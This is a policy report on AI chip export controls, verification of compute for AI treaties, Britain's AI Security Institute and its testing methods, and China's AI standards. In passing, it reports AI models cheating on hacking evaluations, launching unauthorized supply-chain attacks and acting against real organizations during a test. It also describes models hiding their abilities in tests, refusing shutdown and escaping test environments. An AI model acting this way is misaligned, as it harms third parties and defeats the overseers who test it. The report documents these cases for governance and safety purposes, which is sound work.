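| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it checks or limits | Closest it comes to a rule on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Withdrawn | Chips per country; data-centre security | A licence to export the weights of large closed models |
| January 2026 rule on sales to China | In force | Chip performance, customers and site security | Limits on passing on weights trained on rented chips |
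| November 2026 rule on remote access | In force | Large-scale computing for companies from embargoed countries | None |
| Gulf approvals of November 2025 | Granted | Security and reporting | None announced |
| American AI Exports Program | Created in 2025 | Contents of export packages | Measures to secure models |
| Chip Security Act | In the House defence bill | Whether someone has diverted chips | None |

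### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, has become the main test of how well the United States enforces its chip controls. US officials began investigating the company in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed while American and Singaporean officials inspected a site, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

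In November 2026 the US government confirmed that it was conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence they are unlikely to get. In the listing, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

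On 8 December the Justice Department announced charges against Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company that the department links to Megaspeed. Prosecutors allege that he and others conspired to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China. The group allegedly shipped the real machines and kept non-working replicas to show American inspectors, according to *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

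If the allegations are true, the servers had enough computing power to matter for model standards. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips. At the same speed and efficiency as in the earlier example, those chips could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under seven weeks. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that China has received a total of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the servers in the indictment would account for well under a tenth of that.

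Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. On 3 December 2026, however, he told a Senate committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips", according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). His later statement is good evidence that smuggling occurs, since he has a reason to play it down, but it does not establish what Megaspeed did.

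Inspectors could better detect replicas like the alleged ones by asking every server to sign a random number with the key in its chip, which a hollow copy could not do. Location checks would help for the same reason. But they would not detect remote rental, because the chips would be where they were supposed to be. Megaspeed is also suspected of renting chips remotely to Chinese companies, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Such rentals may have been legal before November. The new rule implies that some were not, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

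### Six ways to check a rival's computing

An export licence lets one government supervise companies, whereas an AI treaty would require governments to check one another. Suppose the United States and China agreed that no developer could widely deploy a frontier model until tests showed that it gave little help with weapons of mass destruction. Each government would want to know that the other's developers had tested the same model they were running, that the results were genuine, and that nobody was training or running an untested model elsewhere.

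Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check this for projects that use thousands of chips for months:

1. Security features in the chips let them run only approved software and keep a protected record of their work. This could give the most detailed view, but inspectors would have to trust the manufacturer, and owners might have to replace older chips.
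2. Network taps copy the data passing between chips. A secure computer then checks whether the data fits the work that the owner declared. Some versions could work with existing chips.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signs of how much computing took place. Inspectors rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, and check that the total matches the readings.
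4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. Interviews with staff may reveal contradictions.
6. Intelligence agencies look for hidden data centres and false declarations by their usual methods.

The sensors depend on accounting for chip-hours. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H200s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its owner can account for 6.9 million. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the missing 300,000 chip-hours could supply about 4 × 10²³ operations. Someone would have to hide that much work every month for about two years to train a model up to the EU's threshold. Inspectors could therefore tolerate some gaps in the records without missing a large training run in a single month.

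Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one of the six methods could verify compliance by itself, but using several would be much safer. If each method had a 50% chance of missing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice, some would fail together. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

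These methods help with model tests mainly by proving that the right model was tested. Some chips can already run software in a sealed area that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. An evaluator could test a model there without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see the questions. The system would record a digital fingerprint of the weights, which inspectors could later compare with the deployed model's to catch a developer that submitted a harmless version for testing and released a stronger one.

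Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure against a determined state. Even with a perfect fingerprint, the two governments would have to agree on a pass mark.

### What works now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware-related methods by how close they are to practical use. The methods that work now rely mostly on information that data centres already collect. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and electricity meters can show that a building is doing a lot of computing. But billing records do not cover companies that own their chips, and electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

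With more data, software can often distinguish AI training from other jobs. Classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy when the customer was not trying to hide it, but that may still be too inaccurate for an inspector. If one job in a hundred is a training run, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, only about 16% of the jobs it flags will be training runs. A customer who disguised the work would reduce the classifier's accuracy further.

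Counters built into chips would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against an adversary because they are designed for finding faults and software can access them. One proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors, so space is not an obstacle. Developing such a system could take 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use could take another four years.

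The verification methods a treaty would most need are the least ready. For now, developers report their own training compute under the EU's rules, and regulators have no independent technical way to check the figures. Governments could start with human inspectors, who can count chips, install cameras and return to check whether anything has moved. Scher and Thiergart argue that such inspections can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspections are harder to negotiate, however, because they would let foreign officials into a country's most valuable data centres.

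### Whether a rival would trust American hardware

If the Chip Security Act passes, American companies and officials will decide how to verify the location of exported chips. Hundreds of thousands of chips might soon have the same verification mechanism, and negotiators of a later treaty could save years by using it. The United States would then have shaped the treaty's technical rules before negotiations began.

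China would have good reason to object. An American manufacturer could hide a function that copies model weights or turns off the chip, and even a location system that worked only as described would show Washington where foreign data centres are. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied having installed. A year later Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). American officials would be just as suspicious of a Chinese chip used to verify its owner's compliance.

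Separate devices such as network taps would be easier to agree on, because both countries could help design them and examine them before use. Each side could pick devices at random and take them apart. If someone had tampered with 1% of a large batch, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered device about 95% of the time. The examiners would still have to recognize the alteration, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scan of a finished chip to its published design as an unsolved research problem.

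Keeping verification separate from punishment would also help, because a chip that can only report violations is much less threatening than one a foreign government can switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a mechanism can do both, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. Congress has little reason to design the Chip Security Act this way, since the Act is meant to catch smugglers. But a mechanism that only the United States controls would probably be useless for a treaty with China.

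### Whether the controls help the US set standards

The best argument that export controls strengthen American standard-setting is that they leave fewer places to train a frontier model. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating AI chips reduces the number of governments a verification agreement needs. If the controls and strong security kept the United States well ahead, it could for a time regulate frontier development through its own law. Governments that want American chips also have a reason to cooperate with Washington on security, and later perhaps on testing.

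Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chips, models and rules faster. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond to the November rule by training models at home and running them abroad. If they trained on Chinese chips, BIS would have no licence to attach conditions to. China was trying to make its own advanced chips long before the controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much more urgent reason to buy them.

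Both sides can be right about different periods. In the Malaysian example, the controls are powerful while the alternative is worth $7 billion and much weaker once it is worth $9 billion. If restrictions make Chinese chips improve faster, the United States gains influence now but loses it sooner. Ansari similarly warns that a few manufacturers' dominance of the chip supply may end before the best verification methods are ready. More efficient training would also weaken the controls, as it weakens compute thresholds.

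The AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling Blackwell chips to China might slow Chinese developers, but it would not require China to accept inspections or tests. Selling the chips under a conditional licence could give inspectors some access, though it would also give a rival more computing power. Congress may reasonably decide that slowing China matters more, but it should not then expect the ban to bring China closer to American testing standards.

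The United States has more leverage over the Gulf states and Southeast Asia, which want large numbers of chips and are further from making their own. An export licence could require a data centre in Malaysia to offer only models with a satisfactory test report. This condition would apply even to Chinese open-weight models running on American chips, which US rules for American developers cannot cover. It would also give Malaysia a reason to buy Chinese chips, so the test would have to be cheap and easy to justify. BIS would also have to be able to show the test to foreign companies, which rules out the NSA's classified benchmark.

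## The British institute and the international network of institutes

The United Kingdom has no law on frontier models, and Google DeepMind, the only leading developer based there, belongs to an American company. But Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023 and freely shares much of what it learns about testing. If American officials wanted a test they could show to a data centre in Malaysia, they might well run it on British software.

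A government that wants to test models has to write tasks, build secure systems to run them on, and find a way to grade thousands of answers. Borrowing another country's tools saves much of that work and makes the two countries' results easier to compare. In the coordination game described earlier, each state preferred its own standard, but a state that hasn't written a test gives up much less by adopting another state's standard.

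A British method adopted abroad could also help determine whether a company has complied with the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, even though Britain has no vote on either law. This is because both laws refer to the state of the art and industry best practice.

### What the institute can ask for

The institute can ask a developer for early access to a model, a version with its safeguards switched off, or details of how those safeguards work, but the developer can refuse. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release.

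At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to testing before release, but Computer Weekly later reported MPs' concern that some had not given the British institute access. The government then promised binding rules for the most powerful models and a statutory footing for the institute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By April 2026 the emphasis had changed, and a minister told Parliament that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, while the institute's role was to build evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety in November.

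The AI Security Institute has made agreements with developers one at a time. It lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. According to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the institute's early tests found dozens of vulnerabilities.

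If the institute finds a way round a model's safeguards a week before launch, the developer will usually want to fix the problem, since customers and attackers might find it too. But if the developer thinks the risk is acceptable and the institute doesn't, the developer can still launch the model. The Commons committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a power to stop a release and the lack of any definition of acceptable risk.

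The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the technical practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need. The paper argues that progress has outpaced several existing practices and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute's tests that year support this. It found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (breaking into a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

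The institute hopes to develop best practice with companies and other governments, which could later inform formal standards. It says it is not trying to impose requirements. Developing best practice first is sensible, because nobody can write a good standard for monitoring a model during training until someone has shown that the monitoring works. A company can still ignore the institute's advice, unless a regulator elsewhere begins to treat it as the state of the art.

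### Inspect

The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, software for running evaluations, which it made freely available in 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, instructions for how the model should attempt them (including which tools it can use), and a method of grading. Inspect gives the model the tasks, handles errors and records what happened. The tester can run the same evaluation on a second model by changing little more than the model's name.

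Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. The AI Security Institute has also released dozens of ready-made tests. In June 2026 it published more of its research software with an engineering guide, which it suggests other organizations could use as a model for their own testing platforms.

Shared software affects standards partly through convenience. A small institute in a hurry will often choose from existing tests and keep their default settings. If a shared collection has forty tests on hacking and two on manipulation, most of its users will probably learn more about hacking than about manipulation. Engineers also tend to take the system they have learned to their next job.

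Inspect does not determine the pass mark, which governments still have to set. Its code is open, so users can also alter it. The NSA could run its classified benchmark on Inspect without showing Britain the questions or the result.

### How many tries a model gets

The choice of method can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it has at least a 50% chance of completing a particular hacking task, and the model succeeds on 10% of attempts. With one try, it completes the task 10% of the time. If it gets *n* independent tries and only needs to succeed once, its chance of success is

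1 − 0.9ⁿ

| Tries allowed | Chance of at least one success | Above the 50% line? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No |
| 5 | 41% | No |
| 7 | 52% | Yes |
| 10 | 65% | Yes |
| 20 | 88% | Yes |

The legislature could write the 50% threshold into law, but whoever sets the number of tries would still decide whether the model counts as dangerous. If a technical committee raised the number from five to seven, the model would legally count as dangerous even though the threshold stayed the same.

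The formula works only if the attempts are independent and the chance of success is the same each time. A model that always completes one task in ten and never completes the other nine also averages 10%, but its score stays at 10% however many attempts it gets. Testers therefore have to run the extra attempts rather than calculate the result from a single one.

The right number of attempts also depends on the danger being tested. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked and can easily try again, so a hacking test should allow many attempts. A novice following a model's instructions in a laboratory might spend weeks on each attempt and never learn which step was wrong, so allowing ten attempts would be less realistic there.

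Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use on each attempt. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits changed estimates of how capable AI agents were, how hard a task they could complete, and how fast the frontier was moving. Testing with high limits is expensive, so a poorly funded institute may underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with a model. The British institute has released a tool that concentrates computing on the tasks where results are still uncertain, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

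### The network of institutes

Governments agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes that November. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

National priorities soon changed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The United States dropped "safety" from its centre's name a few months later. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator (UK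 government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

The new name describes a narrower job. Governments that disagree about whether an AI model is acceptably safe can still agree on how to calculate a margin of error. The narrower job probably helped keep the United States involved. NIST (2026) said after the San Diego meeting that the American centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that the emerging consensus reflected much of the centre's own work.

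The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It warns that the number of attempts affects results, and tells evaluators to record how they combine attempts, report margins of error, keep full logs, and state whether the model's safeguards were on.

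Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model, and if they do this on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will be too high. The guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final test. This makes the score fairer but less precise. A 200-question test might leave 50 questions for the final score, and if the model gets half of them right, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, compared with 7 for all 200. The guidance adds that the number of questions matters more than the exact percentages, so a larger test would make the score more precise.

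What the guidance leaves out is just as important for frontier models. It doesn't cover attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It leaves AI agents mostly to other documents and doesn't explain how to interpret results. A government worried about novices making a pathogen, or an agent breaking into a power company, would need most of what the guidance leaves out.

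The guidance builds on a draft by NIST and recommends two software packages, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. American officials may therefore have influenced the text more than Britain's role as coordinator suggests. Australia's government has already republished the guidance for its own evaluators in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

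### What happened when institutes tested together

The network runs joint tests mainly to find out why competent testers get different results. American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first in November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and whether it made things up about a text they had given it. Small differences in method affected the results. One possible cause is that the companies hosting an open model may compress or configure it differently, so two institutes testing nominally the same model can measure different abilities. In its guidance, the network now tells evaluators to record which hosting company they used.

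Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025. Members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get round safeguards. The models' safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI models that graded the answers, and the testers concluded that the human reviewers needed clearer instructions too.

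Disagreement between graders can look like a difference between languages. Suppose a model safely refuses 90% of harmful prompts in both English and Telugu. A grader that mislabels 2% of English answers and 10% of Telugu answers would report refusal rates of about 88% in English and 82% in Telugu. A regulator might then demand better Telugu safeguards when the fault was in the grading.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The tasks concerned leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The testers cared more about the method than about ranking models, which was reasonable at that stage. An agent can fail because it lacks an ability, because its tools are badly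 set up or because it has run out of time, and a score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises do not include the United States, although it stayed in the network and has continued to work directly with Britain. In July 2026 the two countries' institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. The British institute separately found that two other open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. This finding is much better evidence for CEPS's estimate of a six-month gap than the leaderboard votes CEPS cited.

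The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, and its next guidance will focus on agents. Members have also published papers on questions that the San Diego meeting left open. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian paper that favours publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding dangerous data and jailbreak details. A French paper advises institutes with little money to ask first which results would change a decision, and to begin testing with cheap tests.

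### Three models of cooperation

Before the network's launch, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) set out three ways institutes could help write standards. A small group of like-minded governments could agree on standards. The United States and China could negotiate a basic set, with or without other countries. Or institutes could advise the national bodies that already work through ISO and IEC. The paper judged each option by how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its standards, and how much expertise it could draw on.

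| | Like-minded governments | United States and China | ISO and IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | High | Medium | Low |
| Legitimacy | Low | Medium | High |
| Expertise | High | High | Low |
| Example of a suitable standard | Safety thresholds for frontier models | Plans for responding to incidents | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |
| Result by December 2026 | Guidance on running tests, without thresholds | No standard from the institutes | Management standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 |

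The paper treated standard-setting by a small group and by ISO as compatible. A small group could write a standard quickly and then submit it to ISO, where countries outside the group could vote on it. The paper also expressed hope for an "AISI effect", a version of the Brussels effect in which other countries copy the institutes' standards, especially if the members make them binding at home.

The first option is closest to what happened, but the network has done the easier half of it. The network issued its first guidance 20 months after its launch, which is faster than a typical ISO standard but slow compared with the pace of model development. The guidance contains no safety thresholds, and no member has made it binding. The paper warned that most institutes would need broader mandates and more staff to take on this role. Britain has not given its institute a regulator's powers or a legal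 right to access models.

Setting common thresholds would have been difficult even with more staff, because the United States, the European Union and Kenya would have had to accept the same level of risk. That is a decision for elected governments rather than statisticians. The American change of course made agreement harder, but even a more sympathetic administration would have had to persuade the other nine members.

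The paper's low score for legitimacy also looks right. Kenya's membership makes the network less exclusive than the group of mostly rich countries the paper discussed, but most of the world is still outside it. It helps that the guidance and software are free, whereas ISO charges for most of its standards. A small country can use Inspect without joining anything.

### How far Britain depends on developers and Washington

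On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes another reason: "Because they're American companies". The administration reversed the request in October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026, citing the Telegraph). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

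If American agencies receive a model thirty days before trusted partners do and keep the first seventeen days for themselves, British testers have only thirteen days, and the developer has even less time to fix whatever they find.

The institute faced obstacles besides Washington. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to it (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). There were also legitimate questions about security. Between late July and late September, the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident, and it has since tightened its test environment. No public evidence links the incident to the White House's request, but a developer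 could reasonably want to see those changes before submitting its next model.

Britain's influence through its testing methods is more secure than its access to models. The US government cannot withdraw Inspect from the institutes and companies that already use it. If Britain lost its access, its testers could still work on released models, including open-weight ones. But companies don't give customers versions of closed models without safeguards, and testers need those versions to measure what the models can do. The institute would also find out later than the Americans when a test had become too easy.

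Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest using the institute's expertise within Britain, where it could help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify those firms. Government contracts would then make British methods binding on some suppliers without a general AI law. This would work well for a hospital or power company that buys AI, but it would not give the institute access to an American laboratory before a launch.

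The Commons committee would go further and give the government statutory powers over access. Such a law would have real force over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its staff in London. Anthropic and OpenAI would also have a reason to comply, because they want British customers. Yet the committee acknowledges that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. If the British government demanded access to a model that the US government had told a company not to share, the company would probably obey the US government and release the model late in Britain.

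Britain's cybersecurity agency was in a similar position in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their models had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and announced the discovery on 5 December. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that the British agency confirmed the findings were new and valid after a briefing from the United States. Britain is a close US ally with good cryptographers, but it needed information from Washington to judge the discovery.

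## China's standards and its international proposals

China depends much less on Washington. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies train models only months behind the best American ones. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a government review before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Neither the United States nor Britain legally requires such a review. But the Chinese review mostly checks what a chatbot will say, particularly about politics, and does little to test whether it could help someone build a weapon.

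### Who writes and enforces the rules

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's "most powerful regulator of the internet, data, and AI". The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the CAC and writes most of the technical standards.

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models and tests those of other developers. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing research organization Concordia AI, the vice-chairs come from the national cyber emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state security-testing centre, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The people who write Chinese standards therefore often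 work for the organizations that test against them. The US National Security Agency also writes the classified benchmark it tests against, but China publishes its standards, so outsiders can at least criticize them.

CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, runs the best-known state-backed tests. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies register to have their products assessed. An industry alliance also collects voluntary commitments, and 13 Chinese companies signed one on the safety of AI agents in February 2026.

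Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended. The 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory, while most of TC260's other AI standards are recommended. But a company cannot easily ignore a recommended standard if the CAC uses it to decide whether a service can launch. Caixin Global's *As AI risks rise, China and US search for different guardrails* (2026) describes China's system as layers of general laws, rules for particular technologies, algorithm filings, safety assessments, labelling and ethics reviews.

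### What a chatbot must pass before launch

The binding rule is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It covers services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts models that a company or laboratory develops but does not offer to that public. A service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly every chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC.

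The developer first tests its training data and its model, or hires another firm to do so. It then sends the results, its list of blocked keywords, its data-labelling rules and its test questions to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there try the model themselves and pass the application to Beijing for a decision. A company that builds a product on someone else's approved model goes through a simpler registration.

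The table shows the main pass marks in TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

| What the developer tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
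| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything. Unlike the EU, California and the US federal government, China has public numerical thresholds that a model must meet before launch.

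Most of those numbers concern content. The document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, and the others include discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of privacy. The China Media Project objects that such standards, which the CAC issues in the name of AI safety, encode the Communist Party's control of information. This is a fair description of the first group, but many of the risks in the other groups also concern European regulators.

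The pass marks suit frequent, minor harms. A model that gives an unacceptable answer 8% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing the 1,000-question test. A regulator might accept that rate for rude or inaccurate answers, but not for instructions on growing a pathogen. The refusal test measures only a model's safeguards, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a toxin may still be capable of explaining it.

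In its 2024 document, TC260 told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it set no sample size or pass mark for any of these.

### What Chinese guidance says about frontier risks

TC260 has since written much more about these dangers, mainly in a framework it updates every September. It released the latest version on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, as Xinhua reported in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

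TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI lets attackers with little skill carry out complex cyberattacks, and that an agent may decide on its own to attack a system while pursuing a legitimate task. It describes models that hid their abilities during tests, refused to shut down, or escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems. The last case closely resembles the incidents that American developers disclosed in the summer. The framework also says AI could improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

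The 2025 version warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology as risks.

The framework still needs measurements before anyone can use it as a test. The 2025 version sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, expected these levels to lead to new national and industry standards in its *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The first will probably cover agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that eight standards for agents have been proposed, including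 one on security testing, and that six are priorities for the next year or two.

The framework is non-binding guidance, but regulators can assess companies against it when supervising them, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, in an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). A developer would be unwise to ignore the framework, but could not tell in advance which test result would get it into trouble with regulators.

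TC260 also has a guide to AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) says it began as a draft in December 2024, three months after the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other experts called on governments to prepare for such emergencies. The final guide explains how to classify and respond to incidents but does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. The same issue discusses a legal revision that mentions AI but creates no new duties for developers.

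### Who tests for dangerous abilities

In February 2026, CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Its first results of the year covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful text, but many often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. CAICT does not name the models in its results, so a customer cannot avoid the worst ones. It also has not announced when it will test for the full list of frontier risks.

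In earlier work, CAICT found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China, but in a report from the same period it ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was not close. Another state-led benchmark, under development in July 2026, targets problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, where a model makes things up (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

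The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI provide more detail on frontier risks. The laboratory evaluates models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between models. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. In 2025 it found that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line. Concordia AI, which runs a separate monitoring platform, reported in August 2026 that its risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

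Neither of them can stop a release. The CAC can, but its published pass marks are for content. China therefore has a binding review and a growing set of tests for dangerous abilities, but no public rule connects them. The quickest way to connect them would be to add one of the laboratory's tests to the filing. The filing would still not cover models that developers use only internally, because the 2023 measures exempt them.

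China also has a counterpart to the British institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its creation as a pivotal moment for Chinese governance of frontier AI. The association brings together existing institutions and has so far mostly represented China abroad, so it is not a national testing laboratory like Britain's.

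Binding rules have not made every Chinese developer careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade. It also failed America's xAI and France's Mistral, which came last, so the problem is not unique to China.

### ISO, the ITU and a new organization in Shanghai

China takes part in SC 42, the international committee that developed ISO/IEC 42001, and hosted the committee's first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Chinese experts have led some of its projects. China has one vote on the committee, but it can win support for a draft by sending more experts and doing more of the writing.

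The members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, are governments, but companies can join its technical work. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, China Telecom and other Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt the agency's standards as policy. This gives China a good way to reach governments that cannot afford to write their own standards. But Huawei's proposal around the same time for a new design of the internet's basic protocols failed after Western governments and engineers objected. China has not used either organization to establish an international test for the dangerous abilities of frontier models.

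China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. The organization will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, describes the agreement as a treaty. It is a more formal commitment than membership of the network of AI institutes, which has no treaty.

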